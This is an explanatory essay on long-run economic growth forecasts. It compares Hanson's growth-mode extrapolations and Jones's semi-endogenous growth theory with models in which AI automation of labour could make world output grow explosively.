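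At first an intelligent machine costs far more than the worker it could replace, so nobody builds one. Firms buy ordinary computers instead, which make people more productive, and wages rise with output per person. But computers keep getting cheaper. Eventually the cost of a machine worker falls to the human wage, and firms start building them in large numbers. From then on no employer will pay a person more than the machine costs, so wages fall about as fast as computer prices do.

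In Hanson's more detailed version, machines take over jobs one at a time, starting with those in which people have the smallest advantage. Each job makes the others more valuable, so a machine that takes one worker's job raises the pay of workers elsewhere. Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, compares the jobs to a landscape and the machines to a rising sea. Wages can go up for a long time while the water climbs a steep shore, but if many jobs lie on a plateau at nearly the same height, a small further rise floods them all. In one of Hanson's examples, the share of jobs done by machines grows from a quarter to three-quarters in four years.

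People could still grow richer if they kept a fixed share of the capital. But the machines would multiply faster than output, as in Malthus's account of human population, so each machine would earn less and less.

The growth rate in the simple model follows from a few numbers. Hanson gives human labour an exponent of 0.25 in the production function, ordinary computers 0.02 and all other capital 0.5. General technology improves by 1 percent a year, the human population grows by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7 percent a year. Before machines can replace people, yearly growth in percent is

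(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3

Afterwards labour is something firms buy at computer prices, so its 0.25 moves over to join the 0.02:

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45

Output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The numerator of the fraction is five times larger because more than a quarter of production now depends on an input whose price is falling rapidly. The denominator has halved because more of any extra output can go into building further inputs.

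The result depends heavily on how fast hardware prices fall. If prices halved every four years, the same formula would give growth of 25 percent. If they never fell, replacing people with machines would raise growth only from 2.9 to 4.3 percent.

Hanson calls these assumptions conservative, and in one respect they clearly are, because doubling every input in the model multiplies output by only 1.7, while in many growth models output at least doubles. When he also lets technology improve with experience, machines have to take over only about 4 percent of labour's exponent before steady growth becomes impossible and growth accelerates without end.

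In another respect, Hanson's estimates favour fast growth. Even if people must provide some services, and these keep a fifth of labour's original exponent, output still doubles every 27 months. But his production function has an elasticity of substitution of one, so a scarce human task never permanently holds back the rest of the economy, as it would with an elasticity below one.

### How much two jumps can prove

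The obvious objection to the forecast from growth modes is that its sample is small. Brian Holtz, in a comment on the forum LessWrong, complained that it relied on "just two particular transitions in all of human history". The researcher Ege Erdil replied that nobody can assume present growth will last forever either, and that any forecast needs some model. His reply is fair and supports taking another jump in growth seriously, but it doesn't justify believing that the economy will double every two weeks.

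The two speed-ups look alike, at about 250-fold and 140-fold. If a jump could have multiplied the growth rate by anything from 2 to 1,000, with each doubling in that range equally likely, two jumps would be this close about one time in six. With the jump from animal brains to hunting included, all three would be this close well under one time in twenty. The evidence for a regular pattern therefore depends a good deal on including the growth of animal brains, which Hanson admits "isn't directly comparable" with growth in output.

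He also chose the modes after seeing the data. In the March 2000 draft that Finney quoted, the CES version split the hunting era into two modes, the second only about ten times faster than the first. New estimates for a few prehistoric dates merged the two modes into one. Industry's speed-up is 140-fold if its doubling time is 6.3 years, but only 60-fold if it is the 15 years that Hanson actually finds in the data. The 2008 article uses the 60-fold figure but still gives the next economy a doubling time of "a week to a month". Starting from 15 years, a 60-fold speed-up gives a doubling time of three months, and a 250-fold speed-up gives three weeks.

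Going further back doesn't help much. In 2004 Hanson treated the expansion of the universe as the stage before animal brains, which made growth in the brain stage about 300 times faster than in the one before. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, replaces that earlier stage with genomes, which doubled every half billion years. This makes growth in the brain stage only about 17 times faster.

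Hanson has looked to archaeology to test his model, which requires smooth growth through the hunting era, with no sudden revolution in behaviour 50,000 years ago. His post *Testing My Growth Model* cites finds of stone-pointed spears 200,000 years older than expected and of a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with features of much later villages. These finds count against a sudden revolution. But steady acceleration would also involve gradual change in prehistory, so they are weak evidence that growth came in distinct modes.

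Hanson has said he doesn't know what caused the earlier jumps from one growth mode to the next. His best suggestion in 2000 was that each new mode can start only once the economy reaches a certain size, as farming may have needed enough hunters living close together. That would explain why jumps come after some amount of growth, but not why the amount should be similar each time. Cold Takes sees no strong reason for the modes to follow any pattern in timing or speed, but accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess.

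Hanson defended his case modestly in 2008, writing that nobody should count on past patterns holding but that he found it "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see." The magazine wrote in its opening that he expected a change more dramatic than the farming and industrial revolutions. Hanson remarked on his blog that this was a bit too bold, since his draft had said only that another change "may" come and that it might be just as dramatic.

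In the post on labour from factories, Hanson relies less on the pattern of past jumps and more on a cause. He now suggests that growth jumps when a blocked feedback loop becomes unblocked. People can imagine millions of loops, but there have been perhaps five jumps, so nearly all loops must be too weak to cause one. He thinks people are too quick to assume that machines improving their own intelligence will be the exception. He proposes a simpler loop, in which factories make workers as well as machines. Factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks or months, but new machines are of little use without workers, who take decades to raise. With factory-made workers, output would grow in proportion to capital, without diminishing returns, and could double about every month.

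The small-sample objection doesn't apply to this version of the argument, which would hold even if growth had never jumped before. The predicted speed is less certain. Hanson's earlier model, which included diminishing returns, had the economy doubling in 18 months, while this one has it doubling in one month. For the whole economy to double that fast, the mines and power stations that supply the factories would also have to double in a month.

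## The case that growth is steady or slowing

Many economists extrapolate from the last 150 years rather than the last 10,000, and expect income per person in frontier economies to keep growing at about 2 percent a year, or more slowly. Their strongest reason is that the demographic transition broke the loop in which more people produced more ideas and more ideas supported more people. If that loop made growth accelerate, the older record reflects a mechanism that no longer operates.

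The steady growth since then still needs explaining. Davidson found that most of the papers he checked that project world output to 2100 simply assume that technology will keep improving at a constant rate. Charles Jones, who has worked on an explanation for three decades, argues that growth has stayed steady only because the number of researchers has kept multiplying, which would make continued steady growth less assured than the trend suggests.

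### Five times the researchers, the same growth

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a constant growth rate to American income per person since 1880 and uses it to forecast income in 1987. The forecast would have been only about 5 percent too high. Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year up to 1929 and 1.75 percent afterwards.

Income varies so much from year to year that Jones could not measure a change in average growth with any precision. The average growth rate was less than a tenth of a percentage point higher in 1950–1987 than in 1880–1929, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 1.69 points to a rise of 1.88. So the data rule out a tenfold increase in growth, but not a doubling.

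Even so, they were enough to refute the leading theories of the time. Paul Romer, and later two pairs of economists, had assumed that the growth rate of technology was proportional to the number of researchers, much as Kremer made it proportional to the number of people. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) in 1950 and almost a million by the late 1980s. By these theories, productivity growth should have risen about fivefold. Instead, it showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany, and it fell in France and Japan, although the number of Japanese researchers had more than tripled in 22 years.

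The number of researchers had risen in all four countries, and adding them together gives the same result. This addresses an objection Jones considered, that countries use one another's ideas and so no country's growth should follow its own research. The theories could be right only if some other force had cancelled out the effect of the extra researchers, decade after decade.

### The equation for semi-endogenous growth

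Jones kept most of Romer's theory and changed the equation for new ideas. He set out the full model in a companion paper, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995). With R for the number of researchers, and with A and g standing for technology and inventiveness as in Kremer's model, the new equation is

growth rate of A = g × R / A^(1 − φ)

The number φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is 1, the bottom of the fraction is always 1, and growth is proportional to the number of researchers, as in Romer's model. If φ is below 1, the bottom of the fraction rises as technology improves, so each further 1 percent improvement takes more research than the last. When φ is between 0 and 1, past discoveries still help researchers, but not enough to keep percentage gains equally easy. When φ is below 0, past discoveries make new ones harder.

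Now suppose technology improves at a steady rate, a. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too, which means that R and A^(1 − φ) have to grow at the same rate. Call the growth rate of R n. A^(1 − φ) grows (1 − φ) times as fast as A does. Therefore

n = (1 − φ) × a

and so

a = n / (1 − φ)

The steady rate of growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are. If a country doubles its researchers once and then stops, technology improves faster for a while and ends up permanently more advanced, but its growth rate gradually returns to what it was. Since researchers can't outnumber people, their number can't grow faster than the population forever.

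Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, supply real numbers for the equation. The stock of ideas grew by 1.61 percent a year while the number of researchers grew by 4.2 percent. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.38 for 1 / (1 − φ), so 1 − φ is about 2.6. At these rates technology doubles in 43 years, and keeping up that pace requires six times as many researchers by the end of that period.

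If the number of researchers grew by only 1 percent a year, technology would eventually grow by 0.38 percent a year. If the number stopped growing, the equation implies that technology's growth rate would fall by half in about 24 years and to roughly 0.3 percent after a century.

How quickly growth slows depends heavily on φ. In a later example by Jones, technology starts out growing at 2 percent a year, and its sustainable rate is 1 percent. Growth falls halfway to that rate, to 1.5 percent, in 14 years if 1 − φ is 3, but takes about 200 years if 1 − φ is 0.2.

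Long-run growth also depends on population growth in the more complex model that Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) present in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, which includes physical capital, saving and research spending. Knowledge can also become obsolete in this model. If new ideas become too hard to find to replace the knowledge that is lost, the stock of knowledge shrinks until discovery gets easier again, and the economy can swing between high and low innovation. They chose the numbers for these swings to stress the theory, not to match any real economy.

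### Measuring how hard ideas are to find

In the late 1990s several economists defended the older theories by suggesting that the economy might have five times as many researchers because it had five times as many products to improve. Each product would then have as many researchers as before and improve as fast as before. Totals for the whole economy can't refute this, so Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) also looked at individual products in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*

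"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort that went into it. To measure effort, the paper divides research spending by the average earnings of college-educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This measure counts laboratory equipment as well as people, and it gives less weight to less talented recruits because they earn less.

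Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35 percent a year. They added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment. They included early firms such as Fairchild because leaving them out would have exaggerated the rise in spending. Intel did only 0.4 percent of the research in 1971. For conglomerates, they estimated spending on chip research from the share of patents that concerned semiconductors.

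Research effort on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chips kept improving at the same rate. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or by 6.8 percent a year. Other reasonable choices about which companies' spending to count give a fall of 8-fold to 26-fold.

For the whole economy, the output is total factor productivity growth in each decade, and the input, or research effort, is national spending on R&D, software, books, music and films. Counting films as research into productivity is questionable, but most of the spending is ordinary R&D. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold, or 4.3 percent a year, and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or 5.1 percent a year. Most of the fall comes from the extra effort, while slower total factor productivity growth accounts for less than a factor of two. Bloom and colleagues also find research productivity falling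 by about 5 percent a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for the treatment of cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85 percent of the companies they examined.

These results make the defence from new products hard to sustain. Research productivity falls within single products, where it should hold steady if that defence is right. It also falls for the economy as a whole, which includes any growth that came from inventing new products.

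"Harder to find" is slightly misleading, because Bloom and colleagues measure percentage improvements. They acknowledge that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Chip density doubled more than twenty times between 1971 and 2014, and each doubling needed only about 15 percent more researchers than the one before. Jones later put 1 − φ, which measures how quickly the research needed rises as technology improves, at about 0.2 for chips, 3 for the whole economy, and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. At 3, every doubling of technology multiplies the researchers needed by eight. Chips, the most famous case of ideas getting harder to find, are therefore one of the mildest, and research effort had to rise 18-fold mainly because chips improved so much.

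### Where American growth came from

If growth needs ever more researchers, where did they come from? Population growth supplied some of them, but most came from moving a larger share of people into research. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, divides the 2 percent growth in American income per person since the 1950s roughly as follows:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
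|---|---|
| More capital for each unit of output | 0 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of people's talents | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 |
| A larger population | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

The education figure is fairly well supported. Americans born in the 1880s had about 7 years of schooling and those born in the 1970s had almost 14, and each year of schooling typically raises a worker's earnings by 5 to 7 percent. Jones describes the figure for talent as penciled in. It is based mainly on the decline of discrimination against women and Black Americans.

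The split between the last two rows depends on an assumption. Jones gets 1 percentage point for new ideas by subtracting everything else from the total. He then assumes that a 1 percent increase in researchers eventually raises technology by a third of a percent. Since the workforce grows by 1 percent a year, he attributes a third of a point to population growth and the rest to the rising share of people in research.

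Studies of how immigration and resettlement affected local economies have produced values between 0.7 and 1.3, much higher than a third. With a value of 0.9, population growth would explain nearly all of the contribution from ideas, and long-run growth would be 0.9 percent a year instead of 0.3. Jones suspects that these studies overstate the effect, because some of one region's gain may be another's loss. A value as high as 0.9 would also mean that the number of researchers had barely outgrown the workforce, which is not what the official counts show. But Jones concedes that those counts miss a lot of research, including most of the work of starting a new company.

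An earlier and more formal analysis, *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002), divided growth similarly. It attributed 80 percent of American growth between 1950 and 1993 to education and the rising share of researchers, and less than 20 percent to world population growth. The share of American workers who were scientists and engineers in R&D tripled over those years, but only to just over 0.75 percent.

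Of the sources in the table, only population can in principle grow forever. Years of schooling are limited by the human lifespan, and the share of people in research can't pass 100 percent. Jones argues that growth nevertheless looked steady because both kept rising. A single increase in the share of researchers would have raised growth only for a time, but each increase was followed by another before its effect had faded. The economy therefore seemed to be growing at its long-run rate when it was growing several times faster than it could sustain. By Jones's figures, growth would fall to 0.3 percent a year once these increases stopped, and income per person would then take about 230 years to double.

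Some of this slowdown has already begun. Years of schooling have levelled off among younger Americans. The number of American researchers grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. Over the same periods, the rate for rich countries as a group fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. Including China and Russia removes most of this decline, but much Chinese research may have gone into catching up with technology that existed elsewhere.

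The timing of the slowdown is much less certain than the slowdown itself. Fewer than 10 million people worldwide do research, or one or two in every thousand. Jones estimates that if China, India and other countries raise that number three- to sevenfold, they could raise annual growth by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points for a century. Women were still less than 12 percent of American inventors in 2016, and he cites an estimate that removing the barriers they face could add up to 0.3 points. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, presented to central bankers at Jackson Hole, Jones (2023) again called the extra forces behind American growth "inherently temporary". But in the 2022 review he allows that the old trends might continue for another 50 or even 100 years.

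### People made the technology

One premise of the argument for a machine-driven economy is that better technology caused past growth. Jones's accounts support this premise, but they also suggest that people produced the technology. Ideas supplied about 1 of the 1.3 percentage points of growth in total factor productivity, and the supply of ideas kept up because more and more people searched for them. Capital grew only as fast as output, so it made no separate contribution to growth. The growth that economists credit to technology is therefore not evidence that machines drive growth.

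This doesn't contradict Jones and Tonetti's estimate that most American productivity growth since 1950 would have disappeared without automation. Automating a task raises productivity, but until now people have had to invent the machine first and work out how to use it.

Part of this conclusion follows from how the accounts are set up. Researchers are the only input in their equation for ideas, so anything that microscopes, computers and DNA sequencers contributed counts as the work of the people who used them.

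### If the population shrinks, or the great inventions run out

Even growth of 0.3 percent a year requires a growing population. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) examines what happens if the population shrinks. Between 2015 and 2020, women were having an average of 1.8 children in the United States, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain, all below the 2.1 or so needed to keep a population constant.

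If the population shrinks, technological growth falls to zero. The formula n / (1 − φ) might suggest that technology would go backwards, but people don't forget ideas just because fewer researchers are looking for new ones. If the number of researchers declines by 1 percent a year, all research from now on adds up to about 100 times this year's amount. In Jones's models, a limited amount of research yields a limited amount of knowledge, so living standards approach a ceiling while the population shrinks towards zero.

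If the population falls by 1 percent a year and technology starts out growing by 1 percent a year, income levels off at between 60 and 90 percent above today's. Even if ideas never got harder to find, it would level off at only 2.7 times today's income. A constant population does the same amount of research every year, so living standards keep rising without limit, though ever more slowly if ideas are getting harder to find. Living standards in the very long run therefore depend heavily on whether families settle at slightly more or slightly fewer than two children.

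Jones presents this as a possibility, and it requires the decline to continue indefinitely. Women worldwide were still having 2.5 children on average in those years. He also mentions that groups with large families, such as Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, may make up a growing share of the population, which could eventually reverse the decline.

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, has a separate reason for expecting slow growth. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the great inventions of the century after 1870, such as electric light, running water and the car, changed nearly every part of daily life and could do so only once. He thinks computers changed a narrower part of life. According to Bloom and colleagues, he considers the strong productivity growth of 1996 to 2004 a temporary blip and expects, at best, a return to the slower rates of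 1973 to 1996.

In Jones's theory, growth slows because the supply of researchers stops growing fast enough to sustain it. In Gordon's, growth would slow even with enough researchers, because the most valuable discoveries have already been made. The steep fall in research productivity since the 1930s fits both theories equally well, and Gordon's study of past inventions is not a good basis for saying what remains to be invented.

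The main reply to both forecasts is that they hold only while people do the research. This applies most clearly to Jones's forecast, since the number of machine researchers could keep growing while the population fell. Jones accepts this in his 2022 review, which lists the replacement of human researchers among the reasons growth might not slow and might even speed up, although machines able to replace people in every task then seemed to him "quite far-fetched".

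The reply is weaker against Gordon, because machine researchers could not repeat a one-time gain such as bringing electricity to homes. They would help only if inventions of comparable value remain to be found and the world has lacked the researchers to find them. Jones also considers the possibility that there is a best idea, beyond which technology cannot improve. In that case, machine researchers would bring the world to the limit sooner.

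## The case that machines able to do people's work would make growth explode

One argument for explosive growth doesn't depend on growth having accelerated in the past. It takes the ordinary theory of steady growth and drops the assumption that a country can turn its savings into machines, buildings and power stations but not into workers. With full automation, a country could expand its workforce by investing, because factories could make machines that do people's work.

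In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu use this point to explain why AI might make growth explode when electricity and computers did not. They argue that labour is the only main source of output that investment cannot increase. They wouldn't expect even cost-effective fusion reactors to cause explosive growth. In slides from 2026, Korinek likewise describes labour as the bottleneck of the industrial age and says AI would make it as reproducible as capital.

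### Growth from saving alone

In the factory with 1,000 workers, each extra thousand machines added less than the last because there was nobody free to run them. If some of the new machines can do the workers' jobs, this no longer happens. Doubling capital then doubles the equipment and the workforce together, so output doubles too:

Y = A × K

Here A stands for output per unit of capital rather than the level of technology. Trammell and Korinek describe it as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. If people save a fraction s of output, and a fraction d of the capital wears out each year, capital grows by sAK − dK. Dividing by K gives

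growth rate = sA − d

Output grows at the same rate, and it keeps doing so even if nobody ever invents anything again.

Suppose capital worth 300 produces output of 100 a year. People save 20 percent of the output, and 5 percent of the capital wears out each year. They add 20 and lose 15, so capital grows by 5, or 1.7 percent. Now suppose capital worth only 100 produces the same output, and people save 30 percent. They add 30 and lose 5, so the economy grows by 25 percent a year and doubles in about three years.

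Both economies are fully automated. The higher saving rate explains only part of the difference in growth, since the slow economy would still grow by only 5 percent if it saved 30 percent. The amount of capital needed to produce a unit of output matters most, and it depends on how cheaply a factory can build a machine worker.

### The price of a machine worker

Erdil and Besiroglu worked out how cheap a machine worker would have to be. In their model, labour has an exponent of 0.7 in the production function and can be human or artificial. Using American figures for capital and the workforce, and leaving out wear, they found that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

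cost of a machine worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

With 20 percent saving the limit is about $15,000, and with 40 percent it is about $40,000. For the two economies above, the same model implies that a machine worker costs about $130,000 where output is a third of capital, and about $27,000 where output equals capital. Cutting the price to about a fifth, with some extra saving, would therefore turn ordinary growth into explosive growth.

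One estimate of a machine worker's actual cost is based on computer hardware. If software were as efficient as the human brain, and the brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second, the machine would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. That is right at the limit for an economy that saves 20 percent.

Their estimate looks too low, however. The chip they priced could do the work of about 1.6 brains and cost $60,000, including a deliberately high allowance for three years of electricity. That is $37,500 per worker, while $15,000 is closer to the price of one year's work. At $37,500, the economy would have to save 38 percent of output, and more to replace chips that wear out. But they estimate that hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, so a few years of progress could close the gap.

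Other uncertainties are larger. The brain may perform ten times as many calculations, in which case they thought explosive growth unlikely at 2023 prices. They also left out the cost of a body, and an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding cost around $100,000. Explosive growth is more likely, however, if we consider that a company can train one system and copy it as often as it likes, and that software might become more efficient than the brain.

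In Hanson's model, firms switch to machine workers because computers keep getting cheaper. Trammell and Korinek show that rising wages would eventually make firms switch even if the price of a machine worker never fell. With Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, Trammell and Korinek's formula implies that firms would start building machine workers at just under $1 million each. A machine worker costing four times as much would become profitable after wages had grown 2 percent a year for 70 years.

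But a machine that is only just profitable would not make growth explode. If each machine worker cost $1 million, an economy run entirely by machines would save too little even to replace the ones that wore out. Firms could replace a great many people before machine workers became cheap enough for explosive growth.

### Davidson's report of 2021

Davidson brought this argument together with the historical one in 2021. He gave three reasons to think that growth could pass his 30 percent threshold before 2100:

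- AI could restore the loop between output, workers and ideas that operated before the demographic transition.
- Many models built to explain modern steady growth produce explosive growth once capital can replace labour.
- Growth has risen enormously in the past for reasons that nobody fully understands, and 120 steady years are too few to rule out another rise.

He put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time at more than 30 percent, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than a third. He therefore put the chance of both at over 10 percent. Without such AI, he expected growth to slow, for the reasons in Jones's theory.

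Davidson considers the objection that no large economy has grown at anything like 30 percent. China averaged 9.5 percent between 1979 and 2018, and it was catching up with richer countries. He replies that the same reasoning would have failed in 1400 and again in 1900, when growth reached rates never seen before. This is a good reason not to treat the highest rate so far as a limit. It is weaker support for the idea that growth could rise quickly, since the last tenfold rise in the growth rate took about five hundred years.

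Davidson also pointed out that some companies grow by 30 percent a year and bacteria much faster. The comparison with companies is weak, because a fast-growing company can hire people and buy supplies from the rest of the economy, and the world economy can't. Davidson was "deeply uncertain" about such bottlenecks, though he thought it less than 50 percent likely that one would prevent 30 percent growth.

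The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) responds to both Davidson and Erdil and Besiroglu. It accepts that AI could speed up growth dramatically for a time but says sustained growth of 30 percent is hard to imagine. One of its objections is that demand would limit growth, because people are still the final consumers and even the rich have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what they buy. If owners spent all their income on more capital, it argues, they would end up with the equivalent of China's empty cities.

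Erdil and Besiroglu had already pointed out that in most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the wealthiest residents would take many times the current output, even without any new products. So people are not about to run out of things to want. But they would need money to buy them, and in these models the labour share of income falls towards zero. Demand could hold up only if most people owned capital or received part of the income from it, or if the owners found something else to spend that income on.

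### Erdil and Besiroglu's review of 2023

Erdil and Besiroglu rated how likely each of nine objections was to prevent explosive growth. They use "unlikely" to mean a 10 to 33 percent chance and "very unlikely" to mean a 1 to 10 percent chance.

| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Lasting worldwide restrictions are hard to maintain | 10–33% |
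| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Output could grow about a hundredfold first | 10–33% |
| Automation takes many decades | Growth would be fastest as the last tasks went | 10–33% |
| Developers can't make AI behave as intended | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Past errors have been small or unsystematic | 10–33% |
| New ideas prove harder to find than expected | More machine workers could be enough | 1–10% |
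| People prefer goods and services made by people | The preference would have to cover a lot of spending | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None of them made labour reproducible | 1–10% |
| The laws of physics limit production | The limits are still far away | 1–10% |

On regulation, they cite England's attempt to keep the Industrial Revolution to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. People smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints from the 1780s until the 1840s, when the government gave up. The comparison has limits, because advanced AI needs huge amounts of computing equipment, which is much easier to find than a smuggled blueprint. They accept that this makes AI easier to regulate for now, but expect the advantage to shrink as software improves and hardware gets cheaper.

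Each objection looks weak alone, but there are nine, and if they were independent, these ratings would imply a 9 to 57 percent chance of explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections tend to succeed or fail together, because large numbers of intelligent machines would probably get around several bottlenecks at once if they were very good at solving problems, and leave several in place if they were less useful. This makes it less likely that at least one objection succeeds, which helps explain why Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth at roughly even.

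They are inconsistent about what the odds refer to. In the introduction, they give about even odds that widespread automation and then explosive growth will happen by 2100. In the discussion, they give about even odds of explosive growth if nearly complete automation happens. Both could be true if such automation is almost certain this century, or if the two estimates fall at different points in the range they call "even", which runs from 33 to 66 percent. The second estimate is not far from Davidson's "more than a third". The larger disagreement is over whether the machines will arrive by 2100.

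Epoch AI, the research institute where both authors worked, later built GATE, a simulation that combines a growth model with assumptions about AI development. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that world output grows by 23 percent in 2027 in the standard version, which they call "extremely unlikely". That version's results also suggest that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion that investors had committed to the Stargate project.

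They tried to slow growth in the simulation by assuming that AI developers capture only part of the benefit from their research, that investors doubt whether full automation is possible, and that workers who lose a task can't move to another. Growth still became explosive at around the point of full automation. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible in more circumstances than they had thought, but that nobody should be highly confident either way.

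That seems the right lesson. The simulation shows how strongly the capital loop raises growth in a model that includes it. But investors in 2025 behaved so differently from the simulation that it must leave out something important, and Potlogea and Ho say they can't tell what.

### Two models from 2026

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models how machines might learn people's jobs. Firms produce data in their ordinary work, such as transcripts of calls or records of legal cases, and these data make machines better at the same tasks. If the amount of capital is fixed, the share of tasks that people do keeps shrinking, but each halving takes longer than the one before. Fast progress in a few data-rich fields, such as software, can delay automation elsewhere by drawing capital away.

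The result changes when capital can also grow. More output pays for more machines, the machines produce more data, and the data raise output per unit of capital. In the growth formula, A rises along with K. Suppose growth starts at 25 percent, as in the fast economy above, and each doubling of output raises A by 10 percent. After ten doublings, growth would be about 73 percent a year.

Farboodi and her colleagues prove that output in their model becomes infinite in finite time, although data alone or capital alone would give only finite growth. This holds even if extra data help less and less, capital wears out quickly and tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Wages eventually stop rising, because workers' own data train the machines that replace them.

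The proof generously assumes that data never go out of date, that no natural resource is in fixed supply, and that a machine with enough data can do any task. Skeptics of explosive growth would reject the last assumption, so the model is unlikely to change their minds. But it does show that automation could come gradually, as firms do business and keep records, rather than from a single invention.

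Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask who would pay for the investment in automation. Part of today's investment comes from workers' savings, and automation may reduce the wages from which workers save, so it could undermine its own funding. They define breakaway as the point at which savings from the income of capital and artificial labour are enough to maintain the machines and automate further tasks.

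Suppose output is 100, and half goes to workers and half to the owners of machines, which here include all other capital. The owners save 40 percent of their income, or 20, and the workers save 10 percent, or 5. If automation costs 22 a year, the owners can't fund it without the workers' savings. Then a new round of poorly performing machines cuts output to 95 but raises the owners' share to 60 percent. The owners now earn 57 and save 22.8, so they can pay for all of the automation themselves if its cost hasn't risen.

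The economy in this example has reached breakaway while getting poorer. Edhan and Hellman prove that this can happen in their model if the shift in income is large enough, so an economy that can pay for its own automation may not be growing fast. They also show that breakaway can come well before full automation, while people still do essential work.

Their model holds saving rates fixed, but owners might choose to save less as they get richer. Trammell and Korinek considered this possibility in an economy where A keeps rising. The return on saving rises with A, and under standard assumptions about savers, people would not cut their saving fast enough to stop growth from accelerating, unless they became less and less willing to give up consumption now for more later as they got richer. This exception is hard to rule out because nobody has observed savers at such levels of income.

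### Does everything depend on one exact number?

The capital loop gives steady growth because doubling capital exactly doubles output. If it raised output by slightly less, each new machine would add less than the last, and growth from saving alone would fade. Output would grow toward infinity if the increase were slightly more than double. The Foundation for American Innovation considers this sensitivity the main weakness of both reviews and calls explosive growth "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics". Economists can't measure returns that precisely, especially for an economy that doesn't exist yet.

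Trammell and Korinek's model shows that missing the exact value does less harm than this suggests. They assume that 5 percent of income goes to land and other natural resources, which nobody can increase. Capital, including machine workers, then has an exponent of 0.95. Technology improves at a constant rate, and in the long run capital grows as fast as output, so

output growth = technology growth + 0.95 × output growth

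and therefore

output growth = technology growth / 0.05

If technology improves by 1 percent a year, output in the automated economy grows by 20 percent a year. In today's economy, with an exponent of about a third on capital and a constant population, the same improvement would make output grow by 1.5 percent a year. Automation therefore raises growth more than tenfold, even though the exponent on capital is still below one.

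But the result is still sensitive to the exponent. Growth would be 10 percent with an exponent of 0.9 and 5 percent with 0.8. In this version of the model, explosive growth requires returns to be close to one, but they don't have to equal it. Erdil and Besiroglu get explosive growth with returns as low as 0.68 by assuming that machines also do the research and that new ideas get harder to find no faster than they have in the past.

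The Foundation also argues that increasing returns in one industry need not mean increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria may become more efficient as it grows, but eventually people want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza help little in making those. This is a reasonable objection to models in which growth accelerates without limit, but it does little to weaken the argument from the simple capital loop, which needs only constant returns. If machines can do every job, the economy can add hamburger restaurants as well as pizzerias.

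Davidson points out that models of steady growth also depend on knife-edge conditions. In most models that try to explain technological progress, growth stays constant only if some number has an exact value. Otherwise it rises without limit or falls to zero. Jones's theory avoids this by assuming that population grows at a constant rate, which United Nations projections contradict. If depending on a knife-edge condition discredits a forecast, it also discredits most theoretical grounds for expecting 2 percent growth to continue indefinitely.

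### Energy, land and materials

Supporters of the argument accept that no economy can grow by 30 percent a year for long on one planet. They disagree with critics about whether physical limits would prevent such growth from starting or only end it later.

According to Trammell and Korinek, people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. If energy use grew as fast as output, at 30 percent a year, it would match that supply in about 32 years. Land would run short sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu note that built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for 16 years of growth at that rate. Using energy and land more efficiently would extend both periods.

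Materials look less likely to limit growth. The rare-earth metals in electronic equipment occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so with enough energy, miners could keep extracting them. Natural resources also account for less than 5 percent of income, and Trammell and Korinek see no clear sign of that share rising. If resources were already holding back production, their owners should be earning more. But the present share may be a poor guide to a much larger economy, in which a resource that machines can't easily replace could limit growth much as human labour does now.

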